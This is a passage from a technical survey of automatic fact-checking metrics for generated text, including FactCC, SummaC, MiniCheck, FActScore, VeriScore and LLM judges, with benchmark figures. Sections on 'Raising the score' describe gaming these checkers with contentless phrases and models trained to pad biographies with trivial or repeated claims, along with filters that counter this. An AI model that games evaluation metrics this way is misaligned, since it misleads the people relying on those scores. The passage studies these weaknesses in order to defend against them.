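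Models trained on natural language inference datasets did poorly at checking summaries. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) reports that BERT trained on one such dataset, MNLI, had a balanced accuracy of 51.5% on sentences generated by summarization models, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers therefore created training data specifically for this task.

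### FactCC: learning from swapped names and numbers

Kryściński and colleagues had noticed that summarization programs mostly got names, numbers and pronouns wrong. Paying people to annotate enough of these errors would have cost too much, so they produced similar ones automatically from CNN/Daily Mail articles:

1. A program picks a random sentence from an article, which obviously supports it.
2. A translation service translates the sentence into another language and back, which gives a correct paraphrase.
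3. Simple rules produce wrong versions. They replace a name, number or date with another from the same article, change a pronoun, or add or remove "not".
4. The program repeats or drops a few words at random, so that the network learns to tolerate clumsy wording.

In one sentence, a $12.6 million claim on a house became a $3.45 million claim.

FactCC is a BERT model trained on about a million examples, half of them wrong. It reads the whole article and one summary sentence at a time. Its balanced accuracy was 74.2% on a test set of only 503 real summary sentences, which the researchers annotated themselves because crowd workers disagreed too often.

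Another version, FactCCX, also highlights the relevant passage in the article and the suspected error in the summary. With these highlights, crowd workers needed 178 seconds per sentence instead of 225, and their agreement rose from a kappa of 0.16 to 0.25. They may have agreed more partly because they followed the same highlights.

Most of the errors FactCC missed were violations of common sense, which people spot easily but simple rules can't produce. FactCC also can't detect mistakes in how two summary sentences fit together.

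### SummaC: comparing one sentence with another

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, blamed the earlier failures on the length of the texts. In one of their examples, an article has four sentences and its summary has three, the last of which has no support. Given both texts whole, an entailment network put the probability that the article supports the summary at 0.91. SummaC instead runs the network on every pair of sentences:

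| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

If $E_{ij}$ is the probability that article sentence $i$ supports summary sentence $j$, and the summary has $N$ sentences, the score is

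$$\text{SummaC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_i E_{ij}$$

Here the average is (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04)/3 = 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, it would be 0.985. The table also shows which sentence to correct. In a longer text, however, the average can stay high despite an error. A summary with nine perfectly supported sentences and one invented sentence would score 0.9.

Because a single high value may be a mistake by the network, Laban and colleagues built a second version, SummaC-Conv, that uses all the values in a column. It counts how many fall into each of 50 equal ranges between 0 and 1, and combines the counts using weights learned from 10,000 of FactCC's artificial examples.

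On the SummaC benchmark of six annotated datasets, SummaC-Conv had a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 72.1% for the simple version, 69.4% for QuestEval and 62.8% for FactCC. FactCC reached 75.9% on its own test set but only 59.4% on FRANK. On one graphics processor, SummaC processed about 430 articles a minute, compared with 23 for QuestEval.

Splitting the texts helped some networks far more than others. For a network trained only on MNLI, it raised the simple version's accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%. A network also trained on VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, reached 72.1% with or without splitting. Better training data can apparently provide much of the benefit of splitting.

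Splitting also causes errors. Suppose a summary of the Norrby item states that 340 households must boil their water because of bacteria in a well. The item mentions the bacteria in one sentence and the 340 households in the next, so neither sentence supports the whole statement. Even a perfect entailment network would give the statement a low score against each sentence, so SummaC would reject a correct summary.

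### AlignScore and MiniCheck: combining several sentences

AlignScore, introduced by Zha and colleagues in 2023, compares each summary sentence with longer pieces of the source. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), AlignScore divides the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words), keeps the highest chunk score for each summary sentence and averages these scores. Its training data come from seven tasks, including entailment, question answering and paraphrase detection.

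A longer chunk doesn't ensure that the network combines the sentences in it. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives an example from an interview about airlines. A summary states that some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the interview, an expert accepts the weather excuse and rejects only the labor one. To find the error, a checker has to treat weather and labor as separate facts and compare remarks by two speakers.

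Tang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write training examples that require such reasoning. Suppose they start with the statement "The order to boil water covers 340 households and ends on Friday":

1. GPT-3.5 splits the statement into separate facts, here the number of households and the day.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the number, these could be "The well serves 170 houses" and "Each house is home to two households". For the day, they could be "The city issued the order on Tuesday" and "The order will last three days".
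3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all four pieces of information but not the conclusions.
4. It writes further versions that each leave out one piece, and checks that the corresponding fact no longer follows.
5. The researchers pair each document with every combination of the facts.

| Document | 340 households | Ends on Friday | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | supported | supported | supported |
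| Without the two households per house | not supported | supported | not supported |
| Without the three days | supported | not supported | not supported |

The same statement is thus supported by one document but not by another that differs by a single piece of information. Neither counting shared words nor finding one similar sentence would give the right labels.

Tang and colleagues made other examples from human-written documents so that the training texts would not all be artificial. GPT-4 summarized part of a document in one sentence. The researchers then removed the document's sentences one by one and checked which facts in the summary the remaining text still supported.

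MiniCheck's synthetic training data had only 14,000 examples in total. The main version also trained on 21,000 existing entailment examples that earlier networks had misclassified. AlignScore's training data had 4.7 million examples.

### The shared tests: TRUE and LLM-AggreFact

*TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) combined 11 datasets and labeled each text as either consistent or inconsistent with its source. A true statement still counts as an error if the source doesn't support it. Opinions and small talk are not judged.

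Five of the datasets in TRUE contain summaries, including the annotations from the XSum, FRANK and QAGS studies. Three contain dialogue, two contain fact-checking examples and one contains paraphrases. Most of the texts are short, as *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents* (2023) points out, so TRUE is a poor test of how checkers handle long sources.

TRUE evaluates metrics by their ROC AUC on individual texts rather than by correlations across whole systems. According to the summary in *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo et al., 2026), large entailment networks and question-based metrics did best and complemented each other. Both did much better than BARTScore, BERTScore and n-gram overlap.

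Tang and colleagues built LLM-AggreFact from ten newer datasets. It covers summaries of news, interviews and meetings; answers by chatbots and search engines; and statements from Wikipedia. People labelled every statement, and none of the datasets contains injected errors. Each checker had to use the middle of its scale as the threshold for every dataset, because someone checking a new kind of text has no labels for choosing a better threshold. The table gives each checker's average balanced accuracy and the cost of checking the roughly 13,000 test statements.

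| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | $107 |
| MiniCheck, main version | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1% | $165 |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.6% | $4.75 |
| SummaC, simple version | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5% | $1.87 |
| DAE | 64.9% | $0.26 |
| SummaC-Conv | 62.1% | $0.85 |
| Entailment network from TRUE | 61.0% | $7.39 |

MiniCheck nearly matched GPT-4 at less than 1/400 of the cost. The network from TRUE has 11 billion parameters, 14 times as many as MiniCheck, but came last among these ten systems, so its size did not make up for unsuitable training data. SummaC-Conv did worse than the simpler version of SummaC, although it had done better on SummaC's own benchmark. This may be partly because it was trained on FactCC's artificial errors and partly because the threshold was fixed.

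The averages combine very different results on individual datasets. No checker exceeded 60% on answers to questions written by experts in various fields, while AlignScore, MiniCheck and most of the language models reached 84% to 89% on another set.

Splitting statements into facts before checking them didn't help much. It raised GPT-4's accuracy by 0.3 points, lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4 and multiplied the cost by two to four. Without splitting, however, MiniCheck gives one verdict for the whole statement and doesn't show which part is wrong.

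By January 2025 the benchmark had grown to 11 datasets, and Godbole and Jia measured 77.4% for a seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck model and 76.2% for GPT-4-turbo. Current language models are far more capable than GPT-4-turbo, so these scores are a poor guide to how they would do.

### Word overlap as a shortcut

A summary that copies its sentences from the article is usually faithful. A checker could therefore score well by measuring how much of the summary is copied, without comparing its meaning with the article's. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) tested whether FactCC and DAE do this. They measured copying by *density*, the average length of the passages a summary takes from the article.

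On CNN/Daily Mail summaries from 16 systems, FactCC's scores correlated at 0.36 with human ratings of faithfulness and at 0.59 with density, a measure of how much a summary copies from its source. For DAE, the figures were 0.38 and 0.76. Density correlated with the human ratings about as well as DAE did, and better than FactCC. These correlations do not prove that the checkers rely on copying, because faithful summaries tend to copy more.

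Stronger evidence comes from systems that all paraphrase. Durmus and colleagues selected those with low density and human ratings above 4.5 out of 5. They then measured how often each method correctly picked the more faithful of two systems:

| Method | All systems | Faithful systems that paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| FactCC rebuilt on a newer network | 77.9% | 27.7% |
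| The same, trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

FactCC and DAE did worse than guessing when the systems could not be told apart by how much they copied. The last row shows the researchers' remedy. One part of the network was trained to judge faithfulness, while a second part was trained to predict density from the first part's internal representation. The first part was also trained to make that prediction impossible. The result is a large improvement over the ordinary version, but 59% is still not much better than chance.

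Newer checkers have a similar weakness. Godbole and Jia grouped the statements in LLM-AggreFact by the share of their word pairs that also occur in the source. The checkers were biased against heavy paraphrase, and in summaries and long answers they caught only about half of the unsupported statements with high overlap. The five checkers were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5 and three versions of MiniCheck, whose training data did not prevent the weakness.

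The failure at high overlap matters most for wrong names and numbers. The sentence about 430 households in Sundby copies nearly everything else correctly, and these checkers are least likely to detect an error in such text.

Ramprasad and Wallace's surface-feature classifier supports the same conclusion. Its features were the word pairs and names shared with the source, vector similarity, the proportion of new words and sentences, and the length of the summary relative to the source. SummaC and QuestEval did much worse on summaries that were difficult for the classifier. AlignScore, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini declined less, except where the classifier was confidently wrong. Some of those summaries may have wrong human labels, which would make every checker look worse.

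### Raising the score without correcting anything

Ramprasad and Wallace also tried to raise scores with sentences that have no factual content. They looked for pairs of words that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries and found phrases such as "the document discusses". They then scored this fragment, and a sentence claiming that the summary agrees with the document, both alone and at the end of real summaries. These are some of their more striking examples:

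| Checker | Original statement | Its score | Added words alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 147 people are in critical condition | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| AlignScore | Release date of the PlayStation 4 in the UK | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| MiniCheck | Water has a "structural memory" | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

On average, the additions raised the specialized checkers' scores by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a real error. The gain was often larger than the difference in scores between summaries by older, smaller models and those by GPT-4 or Gemini. A developer could therefore improve a model's ranking by adding a sentence with no information to every summary.

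Averaging causes part of the problem. MiniCheck's 0.49 is the average of 0.005 and 0.98, so the false statement probably scored no better than before. Someone who checks each sentence separately, as Tang and colleagues do, would still reject it. Averaging does not explain the whole effect for SummaC-Conv and AlignScore, whose combined scores are well above the average of the two parts. It also does not explain why a sentence fragment scores 0.98.

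Harmless changes also affected the checkers' scores. MiniCheck's score often fell when a sentence was reworded to express the same meaning with a negation, such as when "mistakenly believed their test was on a certain day" became "did not realize" that the test wasn't on that day. SummaC-Conv's scores also failed to rise when people corrected an error.

The empty sentences hardly changed the scores from GPT-4o-mini, which had also done best on the corrections and harmless edits. But it sometimes relied on facts from its training instead of the source. When Ramprasad and Wallace gave it documents altered to contradict well-known facts, it rated the true but unsupported statement above the supported one in 3.1% of cases. With unaltered documents, it rated the unsupported statement higher in 0.2% of cases.

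### Equal accuracy, different verdicts

A language-model checker and a specialized one can have almost the same accuracy while flagging different statements. Godbole and Jia compared the statements that GPT-4-turbo and the largest MiniCheck model flagged as unsupported. On 5 of 14 datasets, both checkers flagged fewer than half of the statements that at least one of them flagged. A developer looking for patterns in a system's mistakes could reach different conclusions depending on the checker.

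GPT-4-turbo and MiniCheck had the same balanced accuracy on the answers to experts' questions. GPT-4-turbo passed 68% of the supported statements and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, and MiniCheck's rates were nearly the reverse. An editor who has to find every error would therefore prefer MiniCheck here, but it raises more false alarms, so an editor with little time to check them would prefer GPT-4-turbo.

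Checkers can also give a badly wrong estimate of how often a system makes errors. Suppose a checker catches a share $d$ of the unsupported statements and passes a share $s$ of the supported ones. If a share $p$ of a system's statements is unsupported, the checker flags

$$f = p\,d + (1-p)(1-s)$$

With $d = s = 0.8$, a system with 5% unsupported statements appears to have 23%, and one with 10% appears to have 26%. The second system's error rate is twice as high, but its estimate is only three percentage points higher.

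In practice, $d$ and $s$ also vary between systems and kinds of text. On summaries of interviews, GPT-4-turbo underestimated the share of unsupported statements by up to 12.9 percentage points. When Godbole and Jia counted whole summaries with at least one unsupported statement, the error grew to 29.8 points. One of the smaller MiniCheck models overestimated the error rates on the same texts, although its balanced accuracy was similar to GPT-4-turbo's.

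On one set of news summaries, GPT-4-turbo also made large models look better relative to small ones, because it overestimated the small models' errors by 7.3 points and the large models' by only 0.8. Across eight datasets, it was wrong about whether two systems differed significantly for 26% of pairs, and the largest MiniCheck model was wrong for 20%. No checker found a system significantly better when people had found it significantly worse.

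A long source can add to the bias. When Godbole and Jia split documents into 500-token chunks for the largest MiniCheck model, it accepted 6% fewer statements on average. The drop was largest for statements whose words came from more than one chunk. AlignScore and the smaller MiniCheck models always divide long documents this way, so they can reject a correct summary because it connects facts from distant passages.

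### Corrections with human labels, agreement and consensus

Someone who has human labels for one system can try to correct the estimates for others. They can measure $d$ and $s$ on that system and solve the equation above for $p$, or move the checker's threshold until the error rate it reports for that system matches the rate from the human labels. Godbole and Jia tried both methods on texts by six systems, calibrating on each in turn and testing on the other five. The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points.

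| Kind of text | No correction | Solving for $p$ | Threshold matched to the error rate | Threshold with the best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Texts from business data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Matching the error rate helped every time. Solving for $p$ often made the results worse, mainly because a good system makes too few errors to measure $d$ reliably. Tuning for balanced accuracy always made them worse, presumably because it gives the few errors as much total weight as all the correct statements, so the best threshold produces many false alarms. None of these corrections helps decide whether a particular statement is right.

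Other researchers now combine several checkers. Ye and colleagues do so because they consider any single one too unreliable to use as a reward for training a summarizer. They have the model write two similarly worded summaries of the same article and score both with SummaC-Conv and a sentence-similarity metric. They train on the pair only if both metrics give the same summary the higher score. The similar wording also makes the scores less likely to reflect style instead of accuracy.

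The method raised factuality scores for models ranging from BART to newer language models. Two of the measures, AlignScore and FactCC, have biases similar to SummaC's, so part of the gain could reflect a change in wording. Ye and colleagues therefore also had ChatGPT compare the summaries.

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, use the summarizer's other attempts as additional evidence. The summarizer writes 16 candidate summaries and another 64 for comparison. The method then selects a candidate that agrees with the source and with most of the 64, much as minimum Bayes risk decoding chooses a translation. This filters out a wrong number that appears in only a few attempts, but not one that the summarizer writes nearly every time.

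Human evaluators preferred the summaries chosen this way, but automatic metrics gave mixed results. On CNN/Daily Mail, the combined method raised the score on FIZZ, another metric that compares a summary with its source, from 39.4 to 52.4, while choosing by agreement with the source alone raised it to 55.8. The combined method did better on MENLI, an entailment metric, though it also used MENLI to measure agreement among the summaries.

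## Splitting a text into claims and checking each one: FActScore and its successors

A biography written by a chatbot contains dozens of facts and has no source document to check them against. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits such a text into short claims and compares each one with Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.

### How the score works

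Suppose a chatbot writes this about an invented architect: "Elin Berg is a Swedish architect who was born in Lund in 1961 and designed the Norrby concert hall." Her Wikipedia article matches this, except that it gives her birth year as 1951.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Elin Berg is Swedish | supported |
| Elin Berg is an architect | supported |
| Elin Berg was born in Lund | supported |
| Elin Berg was born in 1961 | not supported |
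| Elin Berg designed the Norrby concert hall | supported |

The FActScore is 4/5, or 80%. A single verdict on the whole sentence would be "false", as it would if every detail were invented. Sentences that mix supported and unsupported claims are common, making up 40% of those in the biographies that Min and colleagues collected from ChatGPT.

If $A_y$ is the list of claims in text $y$ and $C$ the knowledge source, then

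$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } A_y \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{|A_y|}$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers, so the score doesn't penalize refusals. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates the method's three assumptions: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims are equally important, and the source doesn't contradict itself. The score measures faithfulness to Wikipedia as a proxy for truth.

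### What people found in the biographies

Min and colleagues chose 183 people with Wikipedia articles, from the famous to the obscure, and asked three systems for a biography of each. InstructGPT split the biographies into claims, and annotators corrected the list, merging claims in 34% of cases and dividing them in 18%. Experienced fact-checkers labelled each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. Where two of them labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on which system had written it.

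| System | Claims per biography | Refused to answer | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 0.5% | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 14.2% | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI, with web search | 40.8 | 9.3% | 71.5% |

These systems date from 2022 and 2023, so their scores are now only of historical interest. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. All three systems made more errors towards the end of a biography than at the beginning.

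The scores depend on how one treats irrelevant claims, which count as unsupported. One sentence in a biography of Ylona Garcia named two television programmes that Wikipedia does not connect with her. InstructGPT's list of the sentence's claims also included the claims that each of these was a TV show, which the annotators marked as irrelevant. Two mistakes therefore made four of the sentence's eight claims count as unsupported. PerplexityAI had many irrelevant claims because it often copied unrelated search results. Leaving out all irrelevant claims would raise its score from 71.5% to about 85%.

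### How closely a program can estimate the score

Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also automated the method. A language model splits each sentence into claims. For each claim, a search program picks five passages from the person's Wikipedia article, and a second model uses them to label the claim true or false.

The second model sometimes relied on prior associations instead of the passages. It accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although the article describes him as a Canadian architect. One version therefore adds another test, which hides each word of the claim in turn and uses Wikipedia to estimate how probable that word is. This version counts a claim as supported only if it passes both tests.

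The table shows how far each method's estimate was from the human FActScore, in percentage points, and its F1 score (out of 100) for finding unsupported claims.

| Method | Measure | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with passages | Error of estimate | 5.1 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| | F1 on claims | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |
| Small LLaMA model, both tests | Error of estimate | 1.4 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
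| | F1 on claims | 83.2 | 70.5 | 53.3 |
| Random guessing | Error of estimate | 7.5 | 8.3 | 21.5 |
| | F1 on claims | 52.2 | 45.0 | 25.7 |

Min and colleagues report an error below 2%, but only by choosing the better method for each system. Someone testing a new system would not know which method to choose. Min and colleagues recommend running both.

ChatGPT classified individual claims more accurately than the LLaMA model for all three systems, but its score estimates were worse for two of them. Most of its mistakes were labelling unsupported claims as supported, which raised its estimates, while the LLaMA model's mistakes largely cancelled out. Random guessing came within 7.5 points of InstructGPT's score, so an accurate estimate is weak evidence that the verdicts on single claims are right.

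The automatic version then scored 6,500 biographies written by twelve models and by people. The human-written ones were clearly the most accurate. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar scores, although GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT only 37. FActScore gives no credit for the additional information.

### SAFE, VeriScore and RAGAS

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia and rewards answers for containing enough facts. It first splits a text much as FActScore does. It then replaces vague references such as "he", drops claims that it considers irrelevant and searches for evidence on the rest. If $S$ is the number of supported claims, $|A|$ the number of all claims checked and $K$ the number of supported claims that a complete answer should have, the score is

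$$P = \frac{S}{|A|}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and 0 if no claim is supported. With $K = 20$, an answer with 9 supported claims out of 10 has a precision of 0.90 but a recall of 0.45, which gives a score of 0.60. An answer with 24 supported claims out of 30 scores 0.89 despite its six unsupported ones.

The result depends heavily on $K$, which the tester chooses. According to *HalluLens* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 out of 100 with $K = 64$ and 66.4 with $K = 178$. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, at 92.8, but scored only 73.5 with $K = 64$.

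*FactAlign* (2024) replaced the search engine in SAFE's procedure with Wikipedia to save money. This made less difference. The counts per answer correlated with those of the original method at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones.

FActScore and SAFE try to check everything in a text, including opinions, advice and figures of speech. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) checks only *verifiable claims*, which describe one event or state and the details needed to identify it, such as time and place. The program reads each sentence with its neighbours, so it can replace pronouns immediately. It found an average of 2.3 verifiable claims per sentence in continuations of non-fiction books and 0.03 in short stories.

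Three raters compared the claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from the same texts and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. Their instructions were to favour the list with the least unverifiable content, and VeriScore was designed to leave such content out, so the result does not prove that its scores are more accurate. But SAFE's lists did include claims such as "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better".

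RAGAS, a set of metrics for systems that look up documents before answering, includes a *factual correctness* score that checks an answer against a reference answer, without Wikipedia or a search engine. A language model splits both texts into claims and checks each claim against the other text, as Gharsallah and colleagues describe in their comparison of the score with language-model judges. Suppose the reference is "The city told 340 households in Norrby to boil their water until Friday", which contains four claims: the number, the town, the order and the day. The answer "The city told 430 households in Norrby to boil their water" contains three claims, and only the number is wrong. Precision is therefore 2/3, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.57. A true detail that the reference omits would lower precision just as a false one would.

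### The score depends on how finely the text is split

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher. A program might split the sentence into two claims, that he was a French mathematician and that he was a philosopher and food critic. Both are wrong, so the score is 0%. If the program instead produces four claims, that he was French, a mathematician, a philosopher and a food critic, two are right and the score is 50%.

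To measure this effect, Wanner and colleagues applied several splitting methods to the same biographies written by twelve models. The FActScores differed between methods. One method produced an average of 20.0 claims per biography that the original sentences supported. FActScore's own method produced about 32, and a new method, based on examples that the researchers had split as finely as possible, produced 42.3.

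They prefer the method with the most such claims because small claims make an error easier to locate. But more claims are not always better, because some programs produce overlapping ones, such as that Michael Collins was a pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot, and that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11. A single mistake can then count several times. The basketball annotators had the same problem when deciding whether a sentence contained one wrong name or several wrong numbers.

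Splitting can also create errors that are not in the text. A method based on grammatical analysis turned a phrase about John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree", and only 86% of the method's claims followed from the original sentences. Wanner and colleagues recommend first checking each claim against its original sentence and discarding any that the sentence does not support. With their own method, this removed on average only 1.2 of the 43.5 claims per biography.

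Later work tries to define good splitting more precisely. *CREDENCE* (2026) requires that each claim contain only one assertion, that the claims together cover the sentence, that every name in the sentence appear in at least one claim, and that no two claims have nearly the same meaning. It also uses the same instructions for every language model it compares, because differences in the instructions alone had changed a measure of splitting quality by up to 0.14.

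### Claims that lose their context

FActScore extracted the claim "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography, but such a claim is useless for a web search because it doesn't identify the actor. Replacing the pronoun solves this problem and is now standard. For example, *MaxIM* (2026), a study of summarization, instructs one model to split the text into claims that can each be understood alone, and another model then checks the claims in batches.

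Qualifications such as dates and exclusions are harder to handle. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example that, as of 2026, France has 64.5 million people excluding its overseas departments. The short claim "France has a population of 64.5 million" leaves out the date and the exclusion, so a correct statement may look wrong when checked against a source that gives the total for another year. VeriScore keeps the whole statement as one claim, but a wrong year then makes the entire claim unsupported.

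TriQua separates the main fact from its qualifications but checks them together. If a claim contains a population, a year and an exclusion, each is a separate unit. When only the year is wrong, the other two units still count as supported.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on 157 of the ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore study, using Qwen3.5 to split and check the texts. TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore and 8.5 for RefChecker, which splits everything into short triples. The human scores were based on short claims, which puts VeriScore at a disadvantage. RefChecker did nearly as well as TriQua, so lost context probably matters little in simple biographies, though it may matter more in texts full of conditions and dates.

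### Raising the score with trivial claims

A model could get a perfect FActScore for a biography of Joe Biden by stating ten times that he is human. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained one copy of Mistral, a small language model, to write biographies full of obvious statements, and another to repeat easy facts. They also built Core, a filter that removes obvious and repeated claims before the rest are checked.

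Core measures how informative a claim is by how surprising it would be to someone who knew only trivial things about the subject, such as "this is a person" or "this person is famous". If $H$ is a list of such statements, the weight of claim $c$ is

$$w(c) = \min_{h \in H} \left(-\log P(c \mid h)\right)$$

A claim with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.02 has a weight of 3.9. Core drops claims that follow from the trivial statements, then selects the set of remaining claims that has the highest total weight and in which no claim implies another. The table shows the share of claims supported, with and without the filter.

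| Biographies by Mistral | FActScore | FActScore with Core | SAFE, precision only | SAFE with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Full of obvious statements | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
| Full of repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |

Even GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, reached a FActScore of 82.2% after training on obvious statements. With the filter, it scored 0.7%.

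The recall term in SAFE and VeriScore does not remove this weakness, because an obvious claim counts towards $K$ as much as an informative one. It also favors long answers. Song and colleagues found that it penalized short, direct answers to simple questions when other models had added background information.

### True claims that form a false statement

Splitting a sentence into claims can hide a link error, one of the types in the FRANK study, where a summary misstates how events are related. Suppose a summary wrongly says that the Norrby waterworks discovered bacteria after the order to boil water. Both events happened, so each claim passes when checked separately.

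Causal statements present a similar problem. Song and colleagues discuss the claim that winning a 1968 karate championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. Confirming that he won and that he had this reputation would not show that the win strengthened it. VeriScore therefore keeps such statements whole, but a web search rarely finds evidence for the causal link, so the claim is usually labeled unsupported even if it is true.

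Splitting the evidence can also hide errors. *Measuring Text Summarization Factuality Using Atomic Facts Entailment Metrics* (Kriman, 2024) compared the claims of a summary with those of its source one pair at a time. One summary stated that Jordan Williams scored twice as Barrow beat Taunton. According to the source, Williams scored the first goal, Ryan Yates scored the winner and Barrow won 2–1. None of these facts contradicts the summary by itself, but together they show that Williams scored only once. A checker that reads the whole source, as MiniCheck does for short documents, at least has the information it needs to catch this error.

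A text can also mislead by omission, even when every claim in it is true. Min and colleagues show a biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the line of succession but never explains how she returned to it and became queen. A recall term based on the number of claims would not reveal this gap, but comparing the text with a good reference answer could.

### When the evidence is missing or wrong

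Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and that Wikipedia did not support. Three turned out to be true, including one about a memoir by Hibo Wardere that her Wikipedia article did not mention. Wikipedia was also inconsistent in places. One article gave two starting years for Tim Fischer's term as ambassador to the Holy See.

Web search covers more ground but leaves many claims undecided. When Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims from the search results alone, the outcome was as follows:

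| Verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Supported | 55.0% |
| Contradicted | 2.8% |
| Undecided, evidence missing | 40.0% |
| Undecided, evidence conflicting | 2.2% |

VeriScore combines the last three groups as "unsupported", so a text with hardly any false statements could score 55%. Some undecided claims were too vague to check, and others needed a specialist or a whole book to check. One undecided claim was that Japanese people had encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, and no search result mentioned both stuffed tigers and the Meiji era.

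Min and colleagues define the score relative to a chosen source, which makes the verdicts clearer, but the source may still be incomplete. *MedScore* (2025), which adapts claim splitting to medical answers, found that the score changed greatly with the verification method. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if the same program checked both against the same evidence.

### Faster checking

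For an answer of 14 sentences, VeriScore extracts about 23 claims and needs roughly 60 calls to language models and the search engine. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) trains an eight-billion-parameter model to extract and check the claims in one step. It searches the web for each sentence instead of each claim, then gives the model all the results together with the full answer.

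The paper reports that the new method is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore, but its average times, 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 for the new method, imply a factor of about 4.5. The new method's scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80 for single answers and 0.94 for the average scores of twelve models. GPT-4o, given three examples and no special training, reached a correlation of only 0.33 on single answers.

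Agreement on individual claims was lower. The new, faster model found 66% of VeriScore's claims and gave them the same verdict, gave another 18% a different verdict and missed 15%. It was trained on VeriScore's output, so it may have learned VeriScore's mistakes. Rajendhran and colleagues checked 21 answers by hand and found that the model had invented no claims but had missed some in 29% of the answers.

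Even the formula has changed between versions. Song and colleagues count only supported claims towards recall, while Rajendhran and colleagues count all verifiable ones. With $K = 20$, an answer with 40 verifiable claims, 10 of them supported, scores 0.33 by the first rule and 0.40 by the second. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, sets $K$ to the median number of supported claims, whereas Song and colleagues used the median number of extracted claims. Different papers can therefore report different scores for identical answers and verdicts.

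## Language models as judges of factual accuracy

A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model that grades a text by following a written prompt. It needs no special training, so the same model can check a summary, a translation or a chatbot's answer. But its verdict on the same text can change depending on the material in the prompt and the kind of answer requested.

### What the judge receives and what it has to produce

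A judge that receives only the sentence about 430 households in Sundby has nothing to check the number against. It can find both errors if it also receives the newspaper item as a source. It can also find them if it receives a person's summary as a reference, but it may then mark down a true detail that the person left out.

*AutoData* (2026) uses a judge that has no source text to check against. The judge is prompted to list dates, numbers, names and other checkable claims that are clearly wrong, quoting each one and briefly explaining the error. It must leave out anything it is unsure of, because the designers consider false alarms worse than missed errors. Such a judge might catch a wrong date for a famous battle but miss a wrong household count for a small town.

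*InFi-Check* (2026) gives the judge the source document and has it list the errors in a summary by type. The types are nearly the same as those in the FRANK study.

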